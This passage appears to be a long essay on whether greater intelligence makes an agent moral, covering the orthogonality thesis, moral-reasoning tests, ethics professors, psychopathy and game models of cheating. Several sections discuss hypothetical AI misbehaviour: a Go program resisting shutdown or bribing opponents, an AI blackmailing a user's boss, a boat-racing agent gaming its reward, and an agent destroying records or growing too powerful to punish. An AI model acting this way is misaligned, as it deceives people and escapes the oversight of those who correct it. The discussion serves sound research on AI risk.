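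Greater capacity also does not necessarily widen an agent's moral concern. In the mathematical version, every being that matters already belongs to some group and contributes to the total, so an agent with low breadth treats beings crudely but does not ignore any of them. An agent could also use all its extra capacity for depth, for example by thinking very carefully about its own family. Kanwal and colleagues cite research in which people with broad moral concern did not necessarily reason in more sophisticated ways.

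### Tests of moral reasoning

Psychologists have tried to measure moral reasoning directly. Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that children first think of morality as reward and punishment, then as loyalty to their group's standards, and that some later look for principles independent of both. Singer welcomed this theory because Kohlberg considered good reasoning necessary, though not sufficient, for the highest level. But Singer warned that Kohlberg's scoring might favour people with better verbal abilities.

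Researchers can check that suspicion with the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed from Kohlberg's theory. People read dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he cannot afford. For each dilemma, they rank the four considerations they find most important from a list of twelve, and these earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The traditional score is the percentage of points that go to considerations Rest classed as principled. Someone who ranks principled considerations first and third gets 6 of the 10 points for that dilemma.

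*Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports the test scores of two samples of adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent for intellectual ability. They scored higher than their average peers, and even higher than first-year college students four or five years older. But Sanders and colleagues attributed the advantage to superior verbal ability, and found no support for the idea that the test measures anything distinct from it.

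The test may partly measure reading ability. The principled considerations tend to be abstract, and a good reader may pick them out because they sound intelligent. In that case, the high scores are no evidence of better moral judgement. But the result also fits Singer's view that the ability to reason and the ability to see the case for wider moral concern are essentially one ability. If he is right, a test of moral reasoning should overlap heavily with other tests of reasoning.

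Choosing between these interpretations requires independent evidence that high scorers judge better. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) lists six kinds of evidence that would support the test, including higher scores after ethics teaching and correlations with helpful behaviour and civil-libertarian attitudes. The correlation with civil-libertarian attitudes is questionable evidence of better judgement, because a person can reason well and still disagree with civil libertarians. In 1983 the psychologist Nicholas Emler and colleagues found that conservative students could raise their scores by answering as a left-wing radical would. These students evidently understood the "higher" considerations but had preferred others when answering for themselves.

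Researchers still disagree about whether Defining Issues Test scores carry information beyond verbal ability. Stephen Thoma and colleagues argued in 1999 that they do, while Pitt Derryberry, Jones and colleagues, in *Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores* (2007), say that findings on intelligence differ. Even if Thoma is right, a score records which considerations people call important, not whether they reach the right answer.

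Another questionnaire measures how strongly people endorse five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2025, the psychologists Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found that British adults with higher cognitive ability tended to endorse the foundations less strongly in general. If Singer's argument is right, intelligent people should care less about loyalty to their group and at least as much about harm and fairness. But they endorsed care and fairness less strongly too. They may just be less willing to agree strongly with sweeping statements, so the result may not mean that they are callous. Still, it does not support the idea that intelligence strengthens every kind of moral concern.

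### Philosophers and the order of cases

Another way to test moral judgement is to look for influences that everyone agrees are irrelevant. The order in which someone reads about two acts, for example, does not affect whether either act is wrong. If training in moral reasoning improves judgement, the order of the cases should influence philosophers less than other people.

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of moral dilemmas affects philosophers' judgements less than other people's. They compared more than three hundred philosophers with other academics and people outside universities. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people. Someone can save them in one case by switching the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other only by pushing a man in front of it. Most people object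 more to the push, and those who read about the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect by asking some participants to pause and consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they had held a stable opinion on it before the study, were no less sensitive to order than the others.

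This effect may come partly from the wish to be consistent. A philosopher who has just condemned the push may notice that the switch is similar and feel obliged to condemn it too, while one who approved the switch first has already committed to the opposite judgement of it. Consistency would then preserve whichever judgement came first, which is a problem for anyone who, like Singer, relies on it to lead different reasoners to the same conclusions. The effect is not motivated reasoning, in which people argue towards a conclusion they want, because the participants had nothing to gain from either answer.

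Schwitzgebel and Cushman used cases that philosophers discuss because the answers are unclear, and the order of presentation might affect people less in easier ones. They also studied training rather than intelligence. But professional philosophers are practised at reasoning about such cases, so the results make it hard to assume that skill in argument brings stable moral judgement.

### Whether history shows moral progress through reason

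The case for reason may be stronger for societies than for individuals, since each generation can start from arguments that earlier ones worked out. Singer cites laws that prevented foreigners from inheriting property. France's revolutionary assembly abolished its law in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. A few years later the Napoleonic Code let foreigners inherit only if their own countries treated the French equally well, and in 1819 France removed that restriction.

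Arguments about brotherhood may have contributed to this reform, but a country that wanted foreign investment would have had a reason to make it anyway. The philosopher and anthropologist Edward Westermarck argued that moral concern expanded because communities grew, from the village to the nation and beyond, which widened people's sympathies. Singer thinks both explanations are partly right. He adds that evolution should have eliminated sympathy for strangers if it reduces reproductive success, but would have preserved the ability to reason because it is so useful in other ways. That argument depends on reasoning being inseparable from concern for strangers. If people could reason well about food and danger without caring about strangers, evolution could have preserved the reasoning and eliminated the concern.

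In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries and suggested that better abstract reasoning was one of the causes. During the twentieth century, average IQ test performance rose by about three points a decade in many countries, with especially large gains on abstract puzzles. Abstract thinking may make it easier to imagine being somebody else. James Flynn, after whom the rise is named, recalled asking his father how he would feel if his skin turned black. His father dismissed the question because that had never happened to anyone.

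The timing only partly fits. Homicide in western Europe fell steeply between the late Middle Ages and the nineteenth century, before the recorded rise in test scores. In the United States, the homicide rate roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980 while scores were still rising. Pinker himself attributes much of the decline in violence to other causes, including stronger states, trade and the growing influence of women. Nuclear weapons may also have discouraged war between the great powers, regardless of how well their leaders reasoned about morality.

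Part of the decline might be luck, because very large wars are rare and a long gap between them can occur by chance. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern of wars between states. If societies did become more peaceful because they reasoned better, much of the improvement may have come from schooling and accumulated ideas, as in Hall's history, rather than from more intelligent individuals.

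The treatment of animals is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that intelligence widens moral concern. Humans slaughter about 1.5 billion pigs a year, many after lives in crowded sheds. The world now produces roughly five times as much meat as it did in 1961, although its population has grown less than threefold. The skill of engineers, geneticists and economists made this increase possible and lowered the price of meat. Over the same period, intelligence test scores rose, and philosophers, including Singer, published detailed arguments against this treatment of animals.

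Singer can reply that moral change is slow, and that concern for animals was only beginning when he wrote in 1981. Many people who eat meat also disapprove of how farms treat animals, so they may be failing in conduct rather than judgement. Some evidence also suggests that intelligent people go further in the direction he predicts. In 2007 the epidemiologist Catharine Gale and colleagues reported on 8,170 people in Britain who had taken an IQ test at age ten. For each additional standard deviation of IQ, the odds of being a vegetarian at thirty were 1.38 times as high, or 1.20 times as high after the researchers adjusted for sex, social class and qualifications. Yet only 4.5 per cent of the group called themselves vegetarians, and a third of those ate fish or chicken.

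## Whether knowing what is right makes an agent want to do it

Even if intelligence improves moral judgement, an agent might judge correctly and then do something else. Socrates thought this was impossible, while Hume thought judgement alone could never move anyone to act.

### Socrates and Hume

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates discusses people who say they knew an act was bad but gave in to pleasure. He thinks they have miscalculated. A man who drinks too much tonight and suffers for it tomorrow has accepted a large pain for a small pleasure, and Socrates thinks nobody would knowingly make that trade. Near pleasures look larger than distant ones, as near objects do, but a person skilled at measuring them would not make the mistake.

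This explains imprudence better than wickedness, since a thief may enjoy the stolen money for years. In another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that injustice damages the soul of the person who commits it, so committing it is worse for him than suffering it. If that is true and everyone wants what is good for himself, anyone who fully understood that wrongdoing always leaves the wrongdoer worse off would refuse to do it.

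The argument depends on the wrongdoer wanting something that injustice damages. A paperclip maximiser like Bostrom's need not care about the state of its soul, even if it has one. An unjust act that produces more paperclips damages nothing the maximiser wants.

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason discovers what is true or false. A desire does not describe the world, so it cannot be false and reason cannot refute it. Reason can still redirect a desire. A man who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste good will stop wanting it when he learns that it is rotten, but only because he already wanted something that tasted good. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He thought most people felt sympathy for others, so he did not expect them to have such a preference.

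If Hume is right, the orthogonality thesis is easy to defend, but Bostrom argues that it could be true even if some moral beliefs motivate people on their own. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override that motivation. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

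### The argument from moral realism

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what would have to be true for intelligence to guarantee morality:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

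Together these claims imply that a superintelligence, meaning an agent far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, would be moral. For example, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and would stop. Häggström calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not think anyone can rule it out.

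Most internalists make a weaker claim than the third premise. They may hold that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh. A machine could then be slightly reluctant to kill people but still kill them. Others restrict the claim to agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser might be neither.

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) reports 2020 survey results for specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. Of these specialists, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 25.88 per cent favoured anti-realism. They were more evenly split on internalism, with 41.18 per cent favouring it and 44.80 per cent favouring externalism, which allows that a person can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no motivation to do it.

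The argument needs both realism and internalism, and these figures do not show how many specialists accept both. If the two views were unrelated, the share would be about 27 per cent (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. That is plausible, because it is easier to imagine somebody knowing a moral truth and not caring about it the more that truth resembles an ordinary fact.

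Dung's main reply is compatible with both views. He asks what an internalist should think about an amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but has no wish to follow it. An amoralist might teach moral philosophy and give excellent advice. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that an amoralist who says "I ought to keep my promise" is sincerely making a moral judgement, perhaps because the amoralist means only that other people would call it a duty.

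Internalism sets a condition on what counts as a moral judgement, but does not predict what an intelligent agent will do. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can accept that this could happen and conclude that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

The argument from realism seems to work because "knowing what is right" can mean two things. It can mean being able to tell right acts from wrong ones, which intelligence plausibly provides but which need not motivate anyone. It can also mean making a moral judgment in the internalist's sense, which does motivate, but which intelligence may not be enough to produce.

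A realist could answer that the amoralist is missing a fact, as a colour-blind person misses something about red, and that a superintelligence would miss nothing. But a colour-blind person can sort paints by colour with the right instrument. Similarly, a machine could predict every moral verdict, and use its predictions to plan around people's objections, without being motivated by any of those verdicts. The realist would have to show that the machine needs the missing insight for some task it must perform, such as building factories or outwitting people.

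Even if all three premises were true, people might not be safe. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximized. A perfectly moral machine might then replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Whether an intelligent agent would revise a bad goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticise the usual warning about superintelligence without relying on internalism. They think the warning uses "intelligence" in two senses. If intelligence is only skill at reaching a given goal, it can serve any goal. But a machine that escaped human control would need a broader intelligence, like a person's, including the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it matters. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good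 ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. According to the usual warnings, such a machine might realise that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Humans question their goals, and a person brought up to maximise paperclips could decide that this was a poor way to spend a life.

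Häggström replies that the machine could consider the question, but would need a standard for answering it. If a paperclip maximiser wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead, it would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and the answer would nearly always be its present goal. It might agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce total pleasure, and care about neither. The general in Müller and Cannon's comparison arguably supports Häggström, because she gives up the battle for the sake of a war she still wants to win.

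An agent can sometimes serve its current goal by adopting a different one. Häggström imagines a powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a less powerful paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser would accept, because that results in more paperclips. Bostrom gives a more ordinary case, in which others will make deals only with an agent that values promise-keeping for its own sake. The new goal need not be better than the old one, since a powerful AI could use the same threat to make the maximiser adopt a terrible goal.

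The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine could not realise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that stopped making paperclips for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what Lindenfors was questioning.

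Humans seem to change their goals often, so anyone who thinks a superintelligence would keep its goals needs to explain the difference. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. But hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause, so the drive for food is not the only thing they want for its own sake. Häggström's explanation is more convincing. People often don't know exactly what they want, so they try out different aims. They also have many goals, and can use some to criticise others. A banker may decide that her career is not worth it because she also loves her children.

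An AI with many vague goals might change in the same way, but the result would depend on the goals it started with. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, describes a middle position in which reflection leads an agent to one of several stable goals, some better than others. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but they would still have to choose the starting goals carefully.

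### Goals that an agent has to work out

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the final goal of a superintelligence would probably be vague at first. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves undecided whether staples count, whether clips only 20 nanometres long count, and whether an object is still a paperclip if nobody is left alive to clip paper. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

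Petersen thinks a machine can learn a final goal through coherence, which means adjusting beliefs and possible versions of the goal until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. For example, a goal that both demands and forbids very small paperclips has to change. He offers this as a solution to "Hume's dilemma", his name for the argument that a final goal can't be learned. If the machine corrects its goal by some deeper standard, that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen thinks coherence avoids both problems because it gives the machine enough guidance to learn from but is too formal to be a goal itself.

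Petersen then tries to argue from coherence to ethics. A coherent agent cannot be in conflict with its own future self. He illustrates this with the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who cares about her pain unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. To avoid such conflicts, an agent must make plans that its later selves will go along with.

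A program can be copied and altered, so it is hard to say which later versions are still the same agent. Petersen infers that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that continues its plans. It would also see itself as continuing the plans of its designers, who in turn inherited aims from other people. It would therefore look for a version of its goal that fits what all these people wanted. A machine designed to make paperclips, for example, would at least make ones that somebody could use. Petersen thinks this search is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

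The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from a machine's goal back to its designers' intentions, because a machine can understand why it was made without wanting what its designers wanted. A woman may learn that her parents wanted her to be a doctor so that she would be secure, and still become a painter. A machine that treats its designers' intentions as a guide to its own goal must already have some inclination to do what they intended, and coherence does not provide that inclination. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

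He also concedes that the argument fails for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many clips as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size. He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. The figure is low partly because the argument has many steps. If it had six steps, each with an 82 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 30 per cent chance of being right.

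### Whether moral learning comes with other learning

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) starts from how children learn. Babies make sense of the world by forming expectations and correcting them, and the people around them are among the most important things to predict. By nine months they can tell what somebody is trying to do. Later they grasp that other people's wants and beliefs differ from their own. A child learns how a situation looks to somebody else, much as a foraging animal builds a map that is not centred on its own position. At three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or does unjustified harm.

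Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. He accepts that manipulative people can be clever and successful, but points out that they exploit communities others have built. A community gains knowledge best when its members share what they find. For example, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely sooner if companies pooled their data instead of keeping it for competitive advantage.

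But an agent can learn what others want without caring whether they get it, as con artists do. Railton describes an artificial system that models other people's goals and gives those goals weight in its own decisions, but a system could do the first without the second. The cars might share data only because each one benefits from the others' experience. Dung therefore replies that Railton has linked intelligence to moral understanding, while the orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants.

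Railton does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral, so his view is compatible with the thesis. Dung acknowledges that Railton's view could still weaken the case for worrying about AI if the usual ways of building intelligent systems nearly always gave them good goals. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, people who worry about AI sometimes defend the theoretical possibility of a hostile machine and then overstate how likely one is. Estimating that likelihood better requires looking at how developers build AI systems.

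### What built systems learn to value

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence cannot work without values, because an agent needs them to determine what to pay attention to. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so 60 turns allow about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than any computer could check. Ordinary life offers far more possibilities. Animals cope because they evolved senses and feelings that pick out what matters for survival, so they never consider most alternatives.

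Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting human writing. Heylighen thinks they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. A model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would look for machinery and materials. He puts the probability that it would propose human flesh as a raw material at zero, because nothing in human writing, except perhaps discussions of Bostrom's example, makes that a plausible next step.

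This is a good reason to doubt that a language model will resemble the paperclip maximiser, but not to think that intelligence needs moral values. Chess programs also avoid checking every sequence, by estimating which positions lead to victory. That estimate is a set of values in Heylighen's sense, but it does not include kindness. Human writing also contains threats, frauds and war plans, so a model that learns what people find plausible learns about these too. Heylighen worries that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with. He expects developers to prevent this with further training, which would be unnecessary if learning from text had already made immoral plans implausible.

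Further training can also push a model in other directions. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for some results and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Dung points out that developers can train a capable system on more or less any reward, however pointless. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that had learned to circle endlessly in a boat-racing game, collecting points without finishing the race. If the reward determines a system's goal, skill and goals are independent in such systems, at least for narrow tasks.

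Heylighen would reply that a system pursuing only one number could never handle the variety of the real world. Dung accepts that it is an open question whether developers could produce very broad abilities with any reward they chose. Neither offers an experiment that settles the question. They disagree partly about which stage of development matters more, since a model can first learn from human writing and then train on rewards that conflict with what it learned.

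### Whether ethics professors behave better

If knowing what is right made people want to do it, we might expect ethics professors to behave better than their colleagues. In a study published in 2014, Schwitzgebel and another philosopher, Joshua Rust, compared American ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. They asked about behaviour such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. They also checked some of the conduct directly, for instance by sending emails that appeared to come from students. All three groups answered about 60 per cent of the emails, and overall the ethicists behaved no better than the others.

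Opinion and conduct differed most on meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors in other subjects. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors. These differences in what the groups ate could easily have arisen by chance.

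Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, the ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of questions. Meat was the exception this time. The ethicists condemned eating it more strongly and also reported eating less of it.

Socrates could say that an ethicist who condemns eating meat but still does it does not really know that it is wrong. This protects his claim by setting a stricter standard for knowledge, much as internalists protect theirs from the amoralist. But if decades of professional study do not usually produce such knowledge, it is unclear why intelligence would.

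Comparing professions cannot show what studying ethics does to a person. People who worry about their own failings, for example, may be more likely to study ethics, and might have behaved worse without it. An experiment published in 2020 avoids this problem. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. They then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among those who had discussed meat, the share of purchases containing it fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 per cent.

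So teaching people about a moral question can change what they do, at least a little and for a while. The arguments may not have caused the change, because the students could also watch a video on the topic. Either explanation fits Hume's view, since most students presumably disliked cruelty already and learned in class that their lunch involved it. A paperclip maximiser could learn the same facts without having that dislike to motivate it.

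### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include a lack of remorse, manipulation of others, and impulsive or irresponsible behaviour. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists, people who understand morality but are not moved by it. Railton sees them as evidence that impairments in moral and general abilities occur together.

Early research suggested that psychopaths misunderstand morality. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic inmates in Britain drew little distinction between moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. But they tended to treat both as serious, perhaps because they wanted to make a good impression. To prevent prisoners from simply condemning everything, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 American prisoners in a 2012 study that exactly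 eight of sixteen acts were moral wrongs and asked them to pick out the eight. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, although some features of the disorder, including emotional coldness, were associated with slightly more mistakes.

Psychopaths are on average only slightly less intelligent than other people, contrary to the popular image of the brilliant psychopath. A 2019 review by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined the available studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, which means that intelligence accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in psychopathy. Superficial charm and manipulation were associated with slightly higher intelligence, and emotional coldness with slightly lower intelligence. However, many studies of psychopathy recruit prisoners, so they may miss more intelligent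 psychopaths who avoid prison.

These results count against a close link between concern for others and the abilities that intelligence tests measure. They don't refute Railton, because he has different abilities in mind. He cites research in which psychopaths have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and picturing the bad consequences of their actions, for themselves as well as for others. But trouble picturing consequences could explain much of their bad conduct without any failure of moral understanding. A psychopath who learned to picture his own future more accurately might commit fewer crimes while caring no more about his victims.

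## How foresight makes cooperation pay, and when it stops paying

Hall relies on foresight rather than sympathy when he says that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the very short term. If he is right, intelligence can improve an agent's conduct without changing what it wants. Hume's objection would not apply, because the agent would only have to use reason to find a better way to get something it already wanted.

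### Why cheating pays once and honesty pays repeatedly

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when honesty is in a person's interest. Suppose two merchants, Anna and Ben, exchange sealed crates. Each can fill a crate with good cloth or rags, and the table shows the profit from each outcome.

| | Ben sends cloth | Ben sends rags |
|---|---|---|
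| Anna sends cloth | Anna 3, Ben 3 | Anna 0, Ben 5 |
| Anna sends rags | Anna 5, Ben 0 | Anna 1, Ben 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they trade only once, Anna earns more by sending rags whatever Ben does: 5 instead of 3 if he is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if he is not. The same is true of Ben, so two merchants who care only about profit get 1 each when they could have had 3. Greater intelligence would not prevent this, and in the laboratory experiment reported in *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner’s dilemma game*, more intelligent players were more likely to cheat.

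If they expect to keep trading, each can punish the other. Suppose both send cloth until somebody cheats, after which the victim sends rags forever. How much this threat matters to Anna depends on her discount factor, δ, the weight she gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Staying honest is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

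3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 to Anna and cheating 14, but with a factor of 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4.

The discount factor also has to include the chance that there will be another round. If Anna is patient and gives next month's profit a weight of 0.95, but thinks Ben has only an even chance of coming back, her effective discount factor is 0.475, which is low enough that she cheats.

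Under permanent punishment, one misunderstanding ends the partnership. A milder strategy is tit for tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. It starts honestly and then copies whatever the other player did last. If Anna's partner plays this way, she can cheat once, accept one round of rags while sending cloth, and then resume normal trade. She earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so honesty now requires a discount factor of at least 2/3. Tit for tat makes mistakes less damaging, but it works only with more patient partners.

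Even very patient merchants may fail to cooperate. If Anna is sure that Ben will always send rags, her best reply is to send rags too, however patient she is. Foresight makes cooperation possible, but each merchant must also expect the other to cooperate.

### What concealment does to the calculation

So far Ben has always known when Anna cheated. Suppose instead that damp sometimes ruins cloth on the road, so Ben blames the weather unless he finds proof, which happens with probability *d*. Cheating once gains Anna 2 today. If Ben finds out, she loses 2 in every later round, and those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating pays when the gain exceeds the expected loss:

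2 > *d* × 2δ/(1 − δ), which means *d* < (1 − δ)/δ.

With a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is profitable once *d* falls below 1/9. Suppose Anna becomes more intelligent in two ways. Her discount factor rises from 0.4 to 0.9, which would make her honest if Ben always caught her. But she also learns to pack a crate so well that he catches her only one time in ten, so she goes on cheating.

Hall answers, at least for AIs, that an agent that expects to live indefinitely cannot count on dying before anyone discovers what it did, since "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". The model supports this argument. If the evidence survives, so that Ben has the same small chance of finding it in every later round, the chance needed to deter Anna falls to the square of the earlier figure. The table gives the lowest chance of discovery that makes a single act of cheating unprofitable.

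| Discount factor | Ben can find out only at once | Ben can find out in any later round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% per round |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 1.2% per round |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.01% per round |

Repeated cheating is somewhat harder to deter, because Ben imposes the same punishment whether he discovers one theft or ten. Still, lasting records and a long future together are a strong deterrent.

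But a long-lived agent does not necessarily have a high discount factor. A machine built to maximise this quarter's profit could run for a thousand years without ever giving any weight to the next quarter. The argument also depends on the evidence lasting and on people still being able to identify and punish the offender. An agent clever enough to plan for the distant future may also be clever enough to destroy the records, or to use the time to become too powerful to punish.

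Hall also suggests that AIs could guarantee their honesty by letting others inspect their programs. That would raise *d* towards 1, if the inspectors understood the program and knew it was the one running. Inspectors can read conventional software line by line, but a modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers set by training, and researchers can interpret only parts of it.

To show why anyone would want such guarantees, Hall offers a choice between a world in which everyone has to be honest and one in which everyone, including the chooser, can cheat. He would pick the honest world, and most people would agree. In the merchants' game, each player gets 3 when everyone is honest and 1 when everyone cheats. But a selfish agent would most like a world in which it alone can cheat, because it then gets 5. An agent much better than others at deception may have that option.

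### Whether intelligent people are more patient

Psychologists measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Delay discounting is the tendency to choose the smaller, sooner reward. *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found a correlation of −0.23 between the two, so more intelligent people tended to be more willing to wait. *Individual differences in delay discounting* (Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues) reported that, among 103 adults, those who discounted less also tended to have better working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Keeping a future reward in mind may make it easier to wait for.

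The correlation is modest, since intelligence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in discounting. Some people also have good reasons to take the money now. A tenant who is behind with the rent may need it immediately, even if they understand compound interest.

Patience can explain why intelligent people commit less crime only if it also predicts crime. *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2014) used a 1966 school survey in which nearly all 13-year-olds in the Stockholm area said whether they would rather have the equivalent of 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years. The researchers then looked up convictions between the ages of 15 and 31 for 6,749 of the boys.

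Boys who were certain they would wait were 9.3 percentage points less likely to have a conviction than boys who were certain they would take the money at once. That is a large gap, given that 29.1 per cent of all the boys had a conviction. It remained after Åkerlund and colleagues adjusted for intelligence and for the parents' income and education. When they put patience and intelligence on a common scale, patience was about a third as strongly linked to crime as intelligence was.

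Patience as measured here seems to explain little of the link between intelligence and crime. Removing the adjustment for intelligence widened the gap only from 9.3 to 11.6 points, so patience and intelligence predicted crime largely separately. However, a single question about imaginary money is a rough measure of patience, and a better one might explain more.

Only the most impatient boys were noticeably more likely to have convictions. Those who would "probably" take the money at once had convictions about as rarely as those who were certain to wait. The merchants' game suggests one reason, since honesty there depends on whether the discount factor exceeds a threshold, and patience beyond that threshold makes no difference. If crime works similarly, making already patient people more patient would do little to improve their conduct.

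The threshold also depends on how soon the punishment comes. A boy who finds 900 kronor now and 9,000 in five years equally attractive gives a punishment five years away only 0.1 times the weight of an immediate one. At the same discount rate, the weight is about 0.63 for a punishment a year away and about 0.96 for one a month away, which is easily enough to keep him honest with a friend he sees every month.

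Other studies of patience and crime disagree. *Value preference in forensic population*, a review of research on offenders, found two studies that followed people over time. One followed 213 men on parole, all with drug or alcohol problems, for about 14 months, and how heavily they discounted the future did not predict whether they committed further crimes. The other followed the 411 boys of the London survey to the age of 56 and found that discounting did predict crime. The parole study was short, and all the men in it had already offended. Åkerlund and colleagues likewise found that impatience better predicted whether someone committed any crime than how many he committed.

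A person may also correctly predict a later harm to themselves but feel that it will happen to somebody else. Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson (2012), in *Short horizons and tempting situations*, showed people seven pairs of circles with different amounts of overlap and asked which pair best represented how similar they felt to themselves in ten years. In three surveys, each of 145 to 214 adults, people who felt closer to their future selves were less willing to do things like market a profitable food with known health hazards, and were less tolerant of lies and bribes in negotiations. The correlations were between −0.17 and −0.23.

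In a game run by Hershfield and colleagues, students could earn $15 instead of $5 by lying to a partner, who did not actually exist. Those who felt distant from their future selves lied more, although only 30 students played. In another of their experiments, people who thought about their own future selves disapproved of unethical behaviour more than people who thought about the future in general. *Episodic Future Thinking about the Ideal Self Induces Lower Discounting* reports that people who imagined their ideal future selves became more patient and less inclined to cheat.

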